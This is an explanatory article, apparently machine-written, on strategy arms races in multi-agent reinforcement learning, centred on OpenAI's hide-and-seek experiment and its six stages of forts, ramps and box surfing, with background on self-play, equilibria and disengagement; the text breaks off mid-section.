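# Emergent strategy arms races between agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

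## What is a strategy arms race between learning agents?

In a strategy arms race between learning agents, each side's new strategy defeats the other side's old one, which drives the other side to develop a counter-strategy. These arms races appear in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, usually a game. In the best-known case, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two simulated teams to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. At first the hiders only ran away. After about 25 million games, they began to push boxes together and lock them in place to make a fort that the seekers could not enter. After about another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to move a ramp up to the fort and jump in. Within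 another 10 million games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The exchange went through six stages in total.

Nobody programmed the forts or the ramp attacks. The researchers rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, and gave no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Each move paid off only because of what the other side was doing at the time: locking a ramp away is wasted effort against seekers who never climb. (Arms races between states, or between companies that build AI, are a different subject.)

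### Agents, rewards and self-play

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that indicates how good the action was. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights. An episode is one complete game. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

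In hide-and-seek, an episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move, the hiders can prepare, and nobody receives any reward. After that, the hiders get +1 while all of them are hidden and −1 when a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. A hider that moves boxes during the preparation phase gets no immediate reward, so the algorithm has to work out which early actions deserve credit for a reward that arrives much later. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) discusses this problem, which is called temporal credit assignment.

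A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is the other side's equal loss. Arms races are easiest to see in zero-sum games, where a side can raise its score only by lowering the other's. In the hide-and-seek game, the reward for seeing and hiding is zero-sum, but the penalty for straying too far outside the play area is not, because the agent loses 10 points and no opponent gains them.

Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way, with a single network choosing the moves for both sides. The network started from random weights, and its early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. A later version lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

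Self-play is appealing partly because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. Pollack and Blair (1998) measured the effect of this in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, using a deliberately crude learner that mutated its weights at random and shifted slightly towards any mutant that did better. It learned fast against a fixed weak opponent, then slowed down as winning became routine. With a fixed strong opponent, it hardly learned at first because it hardly ever won. The version that played against its own current network outperformed all the versions with fixed opponents, which Pollack and Blair attributed to its chance of winning staying near 50%.

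### Best responses and equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show the remaining terms exactly. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the other player receives the negative of that number.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is a strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always shows rock is paper, which earns +1 every game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, this means both players pick each option at random with probability one third. Rock then earns (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0 on average, as do paper and scissors, so no change of strategy helps. A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria,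 but they all give the same payoff, called the value of the game, which is 0 for rock-paper-scissors.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that standard. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. "Always rock" does worst against paper, its best response, where it gets −1, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. An even mix of rock and paper also does worst against paper, where it averages −1/2, so its exploitability is 1/2. The uniform mixture never averages less than 0, so its exploitability is 0. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the same quantity from the opponent's side, as the best responder's payoff minus what that player would get at equilibrium.

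Not all published figures follow this convention. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) scores a pair of strategies by averaging how much each player could gain by deviating. If one player always plays rock and the other plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, that average is 1/2, although the always-rock strategy alone has an exploitability of 1.

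A player can beat its rival's current strategy without becoming harder to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose one player answers rock with paper, and the rival then answers paper with scissors. Each switch is a best response and earns +1 against the strategy before it. But all three pure strategies have an exploitability of 1, so neither player is harder to beat than at the start.

### The definition from biology

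Researchers who train agents against each other took the idea of an arms race from the study of evolution. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs describe how an adaptation in one lineage, such as predators, changes the selection pressure on another, such as their prey, and leads to a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result may be a runaway escalation, which they call an arms race. They do not suggest that most evolutionary change happens this way.

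The two sides can have different skills and face different pressures. Cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks are in an asymmetric race, where each side has different skills. Dawkins and Krebs think the concept helps explain why the hosts are very good at spotting cuckoo eggs but very bad at spotting cuckoo nestlings. They also note that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They call this the life-dinner principle, because the prey runs for its life and the predator only for a meal. Hide-and-seek is also asymmetric, while rock-paper-scissors is symmetric.

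Dawkins and Krebs list four ways in which an arms race can end:

- One side drives the other to extinction.
- One side reaches its optimum and thereby keeps the other from reaching its own.
- Both sides settle at a mutual local optimum, an equilibrium from which neither moves. Their example is the coevolution of flowers and bees.
- The race has no stable end and cycles indefinitely.

The last three apply to learning agents with little change. Extinction does not, because the researcher normally keeps both sides running even if one plays very badly. The closest equivalent is a side that loses almost every game.

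The biologist Leigh Van Valen had introduced a related idea in 1973. According to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he compared how long 25,000 groups of organisms had lasted in the geological record and argued that extinction rates stay constant over very long intervals. He proposed that older groups survive no better, even though species keep adapting, because their rivals keep adapting too. In a passage reproduced in OxfordStrat's *Leigh Van Valen*, he compared this to a zero-sum game, in which one species' gains roughly equal its rivals' losses. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in whose country Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Red Queen dynamics are therefore continual adaptation that may only keep each side level with an adapting rival.

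This makes win rates hard to interpret. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) points out that one side's average success, such as the share of prey that predators catch, need not rise during an arms race, because both sides are improving. A flat win rate can mean that both sides are changing rapidly or that neither is changing.

### Telling an arms race from joint improvement

Two agents that train in the same environment on separate tasks may both improve without affecting each other. Researchers can distinguish this from an arms race by testing saved copies of the agents' earlier policies. In an arms race between agents A and B, B's old policy scores worse against A's new policy than against A's old one. B's later policy must then recover all or much of the lost score against that same new A policy.

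Rock-paper-scissors is the clearest example. A plays rock and B plays paper, so B scores +1. When A switches to scissors, B's unchanged paper scores −1. B then switches to rock and scores +1 again. For the two agents with separate jobs, an unchanged agent's score would not drop when the other learned something new. Between teammates, it would often rise, since a more capable partner tends to help even a player who has learned nothing new.

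The second comparison must keep A fixed, which the reward recorded during training does not do. Baker and colleagues report that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered a defence against a later seeker attack, so the reward curve alone would not have revealed the defence. They write that the reward likely fell because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

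Two agents can pass this test without responding to each other. Suppose two sprinters, A and B, each get faster through solitary practice and are scored on who wins. When A improves, B loses some races, and when B later improves, B wins them back. Sun and colleagues identify an arms race by its driving force, mutual counter-adaptation. Establishing that force takes another experiment, in which B keeps training against the old A for just as long, to see whether B changes in the same way. If seekers learn to climb ramps when they face forts, but not when they face hiders who merely run, then the forts drove the change.

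### Autocurricula

For each agent, an arms race is a series of tasks that keeps changing. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) named such a series an autocurriculum in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. The learning agents create the tasks for each other, whereas in ordinary curriculum learning a designer picks the tasks and usually arranges them from easy to hard.

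Leibo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-player version of the board game Go, in which the player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns this into a game that has occupied people for millennia.

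Leibo and colleagues call the basic unit of an autocurriculum a challenge, meaning a change in how well one policy does compared with others. When an opponent changes strategy, the learner's current policy loses value while it is still in use, and the learner ends up in unfamiliar situations without having set out to explore. Leibo and colleagues also separate choosing a strategy from the skill of carrying it out. Rock-paper-scissors requires no such skill, but a seeker trying to get into a fort has to find a ramp, move it to the right place and climb it. Each change of strategy on one side can therefore leave the other with a long sequence of movements to learn.

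An adapting unit, such as an agent or a group, can face challenges from outside (exogenous) or from inside (endogenous). In hide-and-seek, the hiders' fort is an exogenous challenge for the seekers. Endogenous challenges arise among the members of a group. For example, herders who share a pasture each gain by grazing more animals, until the grass runs out. They may agree to punish overgrazing, but each would then prefer to leave the enforcement to the others, which creates a new problem of the same kind. Hide-and-seek largely avoids endogenous challenges because all the hiders share one team reward, so none of them profits at a teammate's expense.

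An arms race between opponents is thus an exogenous autocurriculum. Sun and colleagues use "arms race" and "autocurriculum" almost interchangeably, which leaves out the challenges that arise from cooperation. Like Leibo and colleagues, they hold that a new challenge need not be a harder one, and that the same few challenges can keep recurring in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

### Earlier work

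Computer scientists were setting up such contests decades before hide-and-seek. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put a list in order. For lists of 16 items, evolution against randomly sampled test lists got stuck at networks of 65 steps. Hillis then let the tests evolve too, as "parasites" that scored a point for every list a network failed to sort, and obtained a network of 61 steps, one more than the best that people had found. Whenever many networks shared a flaw, the parasites evolved to target it, which kept the tests hard enough to be informative. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the control systems of simulated creatures that fought over a cube. Some pushed the rival away and others covered the cube. In some runs the lead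 switched many times as new counter-strategies appeared, while in others one species stayed ahead throughout. Pollack and Blair saw TD-Gammon as part of this line of work. They argued that it succeeded mainly because its opponent improved along with it and because the dice in backgammon lead self-play into a wide range of positions and can reverse a game until late. Their evidence was the crude mutating learner, which in its original self-play form came to win 40% of its games against a moderately good public program. That is respectable for so simple a method but well short of TD-Gammon's near-parity with a former world champion, so the learning algorithm probably mattered more than they argued.

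## What happened in the hide-and-seek experiment?

Baker and six colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, built the game to see whether competition alone would lead agents to use objects as tools. They presented the results in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In most earlier studies of tool use, as Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* points out, using the tool was the goal, but in this game it was only a means to hiding or finding.

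### The arena and its rules

Each game takes place in a square arena inside a physics simulator. The arena contains two ramps, three to nine boxes, and a random arrangement of fixed walls and rooms that changes from game to game. Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers, so the teams can be unequal.

An agent can move in any direction and turn. It can grab a nearby object in front of it and drag that object along. It can also lock an object in place, and only agents on the same team can then unlock it.

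The agents receive a list of the objects and other agents around them, with properties such as position and velocity, rather than images. According to OpenAI, an agent gets no information about anything behind it or out of its line of sight. A hider inside a closed fort therefore cannot tell where the seekers are.

The hiders' head start takes up 96 of the 240 steps, which leaves 144 that count towards the score. Ignoring the penalty for leaving the arena, a hider's total can range from −144, if the seekers always have at least one hider in view, to +144, if they never see any. Because the team shares its reward, one hider left outside the fort lowers its hidden teammates' scores as much as its own.

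Every defence in the experiment relies on the hiders locking objects during their 96-step head start. The seekers cannot unlock these objects, so the hiders largely decide what the seekers can move.

### How the agents learned

Baker and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. After each large batch of games, PPO shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how far a single update can move it from the policy that played those games.

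One neural network controlled all the agents on both teams, although each agent acted on its own observations and memory. The network learned to build forts and break into them at the same time, and what it learned about dragging boxes in one role could help it in the other. When the researchers gave each agent a separate policy, training still went through all six stages but took more games.

The number of objects varies, so the network must handle lists of different lengths. It turns each visible object into a set of numbers and then applies self-attention, a technique that weighs every object in the list against the others. The order of the list does not affect the result.

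PPO compares how each action turned out with what was expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic receives the full state of the arena, including everything the agent cannot see, such as the seekers outside a hider's fort. The critic never chooses actions, so the agents don't get this hidden information while they play.

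The methods were not new, and OpenAI had already used the same algorithms and infrastructure to train its agents for the video game Dota 2. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in the work and doubted that it was useful after the successes in Dota and StarCraft. Igor Mordatch, one of the seven researchers, thought those games were too closed for their agents to start solving real-world tasks, whereas hide-and-seek gave agents room to keep developing. Jaśkowski was right about the methods, but the experiment is interesting because they produced so much behaviour from such a simple reward.

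### The six stages

The table shows how many games into training each new behaviour appeared. The first five figures come from Baker and colleagues. The last comes from Quanta Magazine, which puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games.

| Stage | Side that changes | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chasing | Both | Hiders run away, seekers follow | From early on |
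| 2. Forts | Hiders | Move boxes together and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers | Climb over the walls of the fort | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders | Lock the ramps far away | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers | Ride a box to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6. Box locking | Hiders | Lock every box | About 458 million |

The agents begin by moving randomly. Then the hiders learn to run away and the seekers learn to chase them. Neither team uses the boxes or ramps yet. A hider's only protection is distance and any fixed wall between it and a seeker, and seekers can walk wherever hiders can.

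The hiders change this by building forts. They push boxes together or against walls, lock them and stay inside. The boxes block the seekers' view and are too high to climb, and the locks stop the seekers from dragging them apart. A seeker that has learned only to chase is left to wander outside, losing a point at every step.

The ramps were there from the start, but the seekers had no use for them until the hiders' forts gave them walls to get over. The seekers took three times as long to learn to use the ramps this way as the hiders had taken to discover forts. Using a ramp to get over a wall requires a long sequence of movements, and a seeker gets no reward for it until a hider comes into view.

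The hiders learned their defence much sooner. They already knew how to move and lock boxes, so they probably had little left to learn except to move ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. This defence takes preparation time that the hiders could otherwise spend on the fort.

Baker and colleagues originally thought the sequence would end here, since the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. No new stage appeared for roughly 270 million more games. But seekers can still climb a locked ramp, and they eventually learned to bring a box to the ramp, climb it, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing. It works because the grab action moves the agent and the box together even when the agent is standing on top. A surfing seeker can also see over walls as it travels.

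Bowen Baker told Thor Benson of the news site Inverse that box surfing was probably the team's biggest surprise. OpenAI acknowledged that it "did not know" its environment supported some of the strategies.

In the sixth stage, the hiders lock all the boxes before the seekers can move, including those they do not need for the fort. The seekers can still climb the ramps, but they can no longer ride the boxes. As in the fourth stage, the hiders defend themselves by taking a tool away from the seekers, and they hardly need to change the fort.

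### How the researchers told the stages apart

The score alone does not show when a new strategy appears, so Baker and colleagues recorded how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of each the agents locked, with separate figures for the preparation phase. They did this for three training runs with different random seeds.

Most of the stages are recognisable in these figures. When hiders build forts, they move and lock more boxes during preparation. When seekers use ramps, the ramps move more after the seekers are free. Hiders defend against this by locking the ramps during preparation, and in the last stage the number of locked boxes rises further.

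Box surfing is harder to detect by measuring total movement, because a box moves whether a seeker is riding it or dragging it along the floor. OpenAI similarly notes that total movement does not capture direction, so someone also has to watch the games. For each stage, Baker and colleagues published traces of the paths that agents and objects took in sample games.

The figures in the table are approximate because each behaviour spread over millions of games, appearing first in a few layouts and then in more, and the researchers had to decide when it counted as a stage. The order of the stages is more certain than their timing, since most stages make sense only as a response to the one before.

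### Teamwork and the shortage of time

Hiders that share a score benefit from dividing up the work. To check whether they did, Baker and colleagues compared teams of different sizes. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

These gains are modest. With enough boxes, three hiders who split the work perfectly would lock three times as many as one. But some games have only three boxes, and a single hider may lock most of those alone. The comparison shows that extra hiders do not simply duplicate each other's work, but it does not show how much they coordinate, because three hiders who ignored each other would still sometimes end up at different boxes.

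Small teams ran short of time for the last defence, and Baker and colleagues think this kept the hiders' average reward falling. The most crowded games have nine boxes and two ramps to lock in 96 steps, so a lone hider has fewer than nine steps to reach, face and lock each object. Three hiders who share the objects equally have about 26 steps for each. With only three boxes and two ramps, even a lone hider has about 19.

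The average reward combines all these cases. Locking everything can be the right strategy for three hiders, but one hider in a crowded arena may not be able to do it, and a seeker may need only one unlocked box to surf. The hiders' average reward can therefore keep falling as the seekers get better at surfing.

### How long the stages took

The number of games agents need to reach ramp defence varies between runs. In a separate test by Baker and colleagues of how scale affects training speed, agents with the standard settings needed 132.3 million games, about a fifth more than the 110 million in the main account. This took 31.7 billion time steps and 34 hours. Runs that learned from much smaller batches of games did not reach ramp defence within the number of games allowed.

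At that speed, five days of training would cover about 470 million games. This is close to the figure Baker gave Benson, nearly 500 million games within five days, with around 4,000 in progress at any time. The whole sequence, up to the locking of every box, took less than a week of computing. More than two thirds of it came after the point where the researchers had expected the agents to stop finding new strategies.

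Two later groups repeated the first four stages. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) used hide-and-seek to test a new system for spreading reinforcement learning over many machines. They kept the original environment, network and PPO settings. Their agents also progressed from chasing to locking boxes, then using ramps, then locking ramps, and they reached the fourth stage up to five times faster than OpenAI's had.

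The speed-up came partly from playing more games per second, but the agents also needed fewer games. Mei and colleagues attribute the drop in games needed to a training system that is less prone to delays and makes the agents less likely to learn from out-of-date games. So even with the same algorithm and settings, the number of games needed to discover a strategy depends partly on how the training system is built.

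They also doubled the size of the arena without making the games longer, so hiders had to search a larger area for boxes and ramps in the same preparation time. With the same computing resources, training took almost twice as long to reach the fourth stage, ramp locking. Agents discovered the strategies in the same order under different software and still reached the fourth stage in a larger arena, so neither result is likely to be an accident of OpenAI's own training system.

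The other repeat, *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), used a smaller version of the game and needed only half as many samples as ordinary self-play. Its method often starts a game from a saved situation instead of from the beginning, favouring situations where the estimate of future reward is changing quickly or is still uncertain.

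While the hiders were learning to build forts, the method mostly picked situations in which they were already inside a room and could easily go on to block the entrance. It mostly picked situations with the seeker near a wall while the seeker was learning to use the ramp. Much of ordinary training therefore seems to be spent waiting for the agents to happen upon a situation from which they can easily learn the next skill.

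Neither repeat reports box surfing, so the evidence for the last two stages comes from the original experiment. The repeats are also not fully independent of it, because Yi Wu, one of the seven original researchers, co-authored both. *AgentGarten* (2026) used a different kind of agent, built on a pretrained model, and these agents made shelters and used ramps within ten rounds of play.

### Other versions of the game

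Chen and colleagues used a smaller version of hide-and-seek, based on one by Baker and colleagues in which a single room fills one corner of the arena. Chen and colleagues' version has two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a room with one door. The hiders learn to block the door with the box, and the seeker learns to use the ramp to get over the wall.

In Baker and colleagues' version, the hiders counter the ramp differently than they do in the full arena. They pull it into the room with them and then close the entrance, so the seeker cannot reach it. This probably suits the layout better, because the room already has walls and the hiders therefore have time to fetch the ramp.

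Chen and colleagues treat the fourth stage as the Nash equilibrium of this smaller game, which makes sense given how few objects it has. With the only box in the doorway and the only ramp out of use, the seeker has nothing to climb or ride. The full arena usually has spare boxes, and its locked ramps stay within the seekers' reach, which made surfing possible. The number of stages therefore depends on what the environment contains as well as on how long the agents train.

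Baker and colleagues also tested a variant that added rewards for food to the usual rewards for hiding and seeking. In another variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The hiders trapped the seekers in a corner, although the researchers had expected them to build a fort around the food.

Confining a seeker to its corner works just as well for the hiders, because the seeker then cannot reach the food, wherever the food is. The hiders had again used the environment in a way its designers had not planned, this time in a game made specifically to encourage fort-building. They could do so because the reward specified the outcome but not how to achieve it.

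Baker and colleagues also tested whether the skills carried over to other tasks, with mixed results. They expected no stage beyond the sixth in the original game. They had been wrong about the fourth stage, so this is only a judgement, but it is a reasonable one because once the hiders have locked every box and ramp, the seekers have nothing left to move.

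## Why does one side's discovery make the other side learn, and what can stop it?

A hider's reward depends on what the seekers do as well as on its own actions. Call the hiders' policy a and the seekers' policy b. The training algorithm adjusts the hiders' behaviour to raise

J(a, b) = E[R],

where R is the hiders' total reward in one game and E is the average over the games that result when the hiders follow a and the seekers follow b. While the hiders are improving a, the seekers' training is changing b.

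Suppose a hider takes action x, the seekers answer with action y with probability b(y), and the hider then receives r(x, y). The average reward for x is

Q(x) = Σ b(y) × r(x, y),

added up over all the seekers' possible actions. If the seekers change b, then Q(x) changes too, even though the hider has done nothing different and the rules are the same. The seekers' policy also affects how the game continues, since both sides move things around. For the hider, the seekers are effectively part of the environment, and this part keeps changing. Researchers call such a learning problem non-stationary.

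PPO, the algorithm in the hide-and-seek experiment, makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted. Before the seekers use ramps, the critic learns to predict a high reward for a hider in a closed fort. Once seekers start using ramps to climb in, these games go worse than predicted, so PPO makes the actions that led there less likely, and the critic learns to predict a lower reward. In a few games, a hider happens to have dragged the ramp away. Those games go better than the critic now predicts, so PPO makes dragging the ramp away more likely, without any hider needing to work out why the fort failed.

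A new seeker strategy changes the rewards the hiders get for their actions, but the hiders still have to discover a counter-strategy by chance.

### What happens when the opponent does not learn

If the opponent largely sets the task, a learner should have little to learn against an opponent with no strategy. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, tested this in a game between an attacker and four defenders on a board 10 lanes wide and 30 tiles deep. The attacker spends energy to create enemy units, choosing each one's lane, health, speed and other traits. The units advance down their lanes, and the attacker wins if a unit gets past the defenders or kills one. The defenders can move sideways and shoot along the lane they are in.

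Hill trained both sides together for 500 games, then trained each side against an opponent that acted at random. The table shows the share of games in which each tactic appeared, averaged over 100 runs.

| Tactic | Both sides learn | Only this side learns | Neither side learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders spread across lanes | 92.6% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
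| Attacker sends units down both flanks | 94.0% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Attacker sends one unit right behind another | 98.2% | 21.2% | 6.7% |

The attacker's per-game figures exaggerate the difference, because longer games give it more chances to use a tactic. Games lasted 83 steps on average when both sides learned, but only 14 against random defenders. When both sides learned, the attacker sent one unit behind another 24 times as often per game, but only about four times as often per step. The defenders' result does not have this problem, because they used their tactics far less against a random attacker even though those games lasted 216 steps.

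Hill concludes that mutual adaptation drives the complexity, but the experiment mainly shows that a learner needs a competent opponent, because the random opponents were never any good. To show that the opponent must also keep adapting, Hill would have had to train both sides, then freeze one while the other kept learning.

### When a counter starts to pay

A counter-strategy usually has a drawback, so it only helps if the opponent uses the attack often enough. As an invented example, suppose a fort keeps the hiders hidden in 90% of games when nobody uses a ramp, and a ramp attack defeats 80% of the forts that would otherwise have held. Locking the ramps away stops the attack completely, but it leaves less time for building, which lowers the hiders' success rate by 9 percentage points.

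If the seekers use ramps in a fraction q of games, hiders who do not lock the ramps succeed with probability

0.90 × (1 − 0.80q) = 0.90 − 0.72q.

If seekers use ramps in a fraction q of games, hiders who leave the ramps unlocked succeed with probability 0.90 − 0.72q. Hiders who lock them succeed with probability 0.81, whatever q is, so locking is better only if q exceeds 0.125. Locking lowers the hiders' success rate from 90% to 81% when no seeker uses ramps, but raises it from 54% to 81% when seekers use ramps in half of all games.

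This helps explain the order of the stages in hide-and-seek. Before the seekers learned to climb the ramps, q was zero, so training would have discouraged hiders from locking them. Similarly, locking every spare box became worthwhile only once seekers were surfing on boxes.

The same calculation shows how a defence can lapse, which is one way adaptation can go in circles. Once all the hiders lock the ramps, seekers who still look for one waste their time, so they learn to stop. If q then falls below 0.125, the hiders do better by leaving the ramps alone, and their forts become vulnerable again. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, recounts a similar model from biology. A gene that makes offspring demand more food spreads until most parents carry another gene that makes them ignore the demands. Demanding food then has only drawbacks, so the first gene becomes rarer.

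A skill can also fade even if it does no harm, because no reward maintains it. In Cartlidge's poker example, once good players stop revealing their cards through their expressions, their opponents gain nothing from reading faces and can lose that ability through drift.

In the last stage of the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders kept locking the ramps and also locked the boxes. They probably kept locking the ramps because the seekers still needed them for surfing, so an unlocked ramp would have remained dangerous.

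### Why counters take so long to find

Even when a counter improves a side's results, the learner has to detect the improvement. In the invented example, if seekers use ramps in 15% of games, locking them raises the hiders' success from 79.2% to 81%. Chance easily hides such a small gain. Detecting it with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) would take about 4,000 games with locking and 4,000 without. If seekers use ramps in half of all games, about 22 games of each kind would be enough. PPO does not carry out this test, but it learns from the same noisy results, so when an attack is rare, its updates favour the defence only weakly.

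The learner must also try the counter before it can learn it. If hiders accidentally lock the ramps away in one of every 1,000 games, they need about 22,000 games to collect those 22 examples.

Strategies that require several steps are much harder to find, because the learner may get no reward until it has completed them all. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a rock-paper-scissors game in which one player must win n rounds in a row to receive any reward. With random play, this happens once in 3ⁿ games on average, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds. They showed that the number of samples a standard learning method needs therefore grows exponentially with n. If the method can start from later rounds and learn the last round first, the number grows only in proportion to n.

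The early steps of a ramp attack earn no reward by themselves, as in the ten-round game, and box surfing requires an even longer sequence of steps. This is probably why the seekers took much longer to find either strategy than the hiders took to find the ramp defence.

The food variant that Baker and colleagues tested shows how quickly this difficulty can grow. In one version, food kept reappearing at random places inside a central square, so the hiders had to build a fort around the whole square to keep eating unseen. When the square's sides were one sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to do this in about 15 billion samples. Lengthening the sides to one fifth of the arena's tripled the training required. At one quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, which would have earned less than the larger fort but was much easier to discover.

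### What stopped the hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues also ran ablations, changing parts of the main experiment to see which ones the progression depended on. In one set, they made the training games less varied.

| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
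| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

With random walls, the agents reached all six stages even with one player on each side and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, larger teams reached only four stages, and single players reached only two. In two of the three settings that ended at two stages, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields, which works well enough against seekers that only chase.

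Baker and colleagues argue that tools are hard to discover because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward. Varied games help because some of them are easy. A hider that happens to start in a small room next to a box can block the room's opening almost by accident, then learn to do the same in harder layouts. In an open arena, a lone hider has to surround itself with boxes before it gets any benefit.

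The table does not show how much agents benefit from varied layouts and how much from the walls themselves, because removing the walls takes away both the variety and the easiest places to build. Results from the smaller arena with a single corner room suggest that the walls themselves matter. Agents there still got as far as ramp defence, although the interior walls never move and only the doors change place between games.

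The amount of experience behind each update also mattered. The standard batch contained 64,000 pieces of play, each ten time steps long. Halving it made little difference to the number of games agents needed to learn ramp defence, but with 16,000 or 8,000 pieces they never learned it. Baker and colleagues do not explain this threshold, but the rarity of successes may be part of the reason. A standard batch contains as many time steps as about 2,700 games played by one agent, so if a useful sequence occurs in one game in 1,000, the batch will typically include two or three examples. A batch of 8,000 pieces covers about 330 games and will usually include none, so the algorithm makes several updates on noise between useful examples.

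In another test, the critic received only the agent's observations instead of a view of the whole arena. With the same computing budget, training never got past the third stage, ramp use. When a hider is inside a closed fort, such a critic has no information about whether a seeker has a ramp, so it cannot predict whether the fort is about to fail. A critic with that information can predict the result better, which makes it easier to tell which of the hider's actions helped. The agents might have reached ramp defence with more training, so this test does not show that a full view is necessary.

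Seemingly minor rules also mattered. Training took far longer when each agent had its own lock than when teammates shared one, and changing the minimum number of long boxes had a similarly large effect.

### Why evenly matched opponents teach most

An agent can only learn from results that vary. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and that the agent wins with probability p. Its average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The square of the reward is always 1, so the variance, which measures how much the results differ from their average, is

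1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p).

The variance is highest, at 1, when the agent wins half its games. It falls to 0.36 at a 90% win rate, about 0.04 at 99%, and zero if one side wins every game. The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so both sides lose their learning signal at the same rate.

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO multiply each adjustment by how much better or worse the result was than the critic predicted. If an agent always loses and the critic has learned to predict this, the difference is zero and the update favors no action over another. At a win rate of 1%, a win far exceeds the prediction and has a large effect, but it happens on average only once in 100 games.

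Self-play tends to keep the win probability p near one half, which fits Pollack and Blair's explanation of why it helped their backgammon program. But variance in the outcome makes learning possible without guaranteeing it. If two players toss a coin to decide the winner, the variance is 1, but they can't learn to win more often because their actions don't affect the result.

Evenly matched players can also stop improving by tacitly cooperating. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess programs that take turns to play white. If every program deliberately loses when it plays black, each wins half its games, as it would in a fair contest between equals. A program that starts playing properly as black could do better, but it may be hard for the populations to leave this arrangement. A 50% win rate therefore does not show that either side is getting better.

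In hide-and-seek, agents receive a reward at every step after the preparation phase, which gives them a richer signal than a single win or loss. A seeker that sees a hider for five steps scores higher than one that never sees a hider, even if both do badly overall. The random layouts also help because a seeker that can't beat a good fort may still win when the hiders start far from any boxes.

### Disengagement

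When one side wins nearly every game, the two sides disengage, and neither can learn from the results what to improve. Researchers in evolutionary computing described this problem long before hide-and-seek. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) studied coevolution in number games simple enough that an observer can measure each player's ability directly. They distinguished this ability from how well the player seems to do against its current opponents, because only this apparent performance affects which players reproduce.

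In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) adapted one of these games to show disengagement. They evolved two populations, called hosts and parasites, each with 25 strings of 100 binary digits that all started at 0. In each contest, the string with more ones won. The parasites had an advantage because a mutated digit became a one 75% of the time in a parasite, but only 50% of the time in a host.

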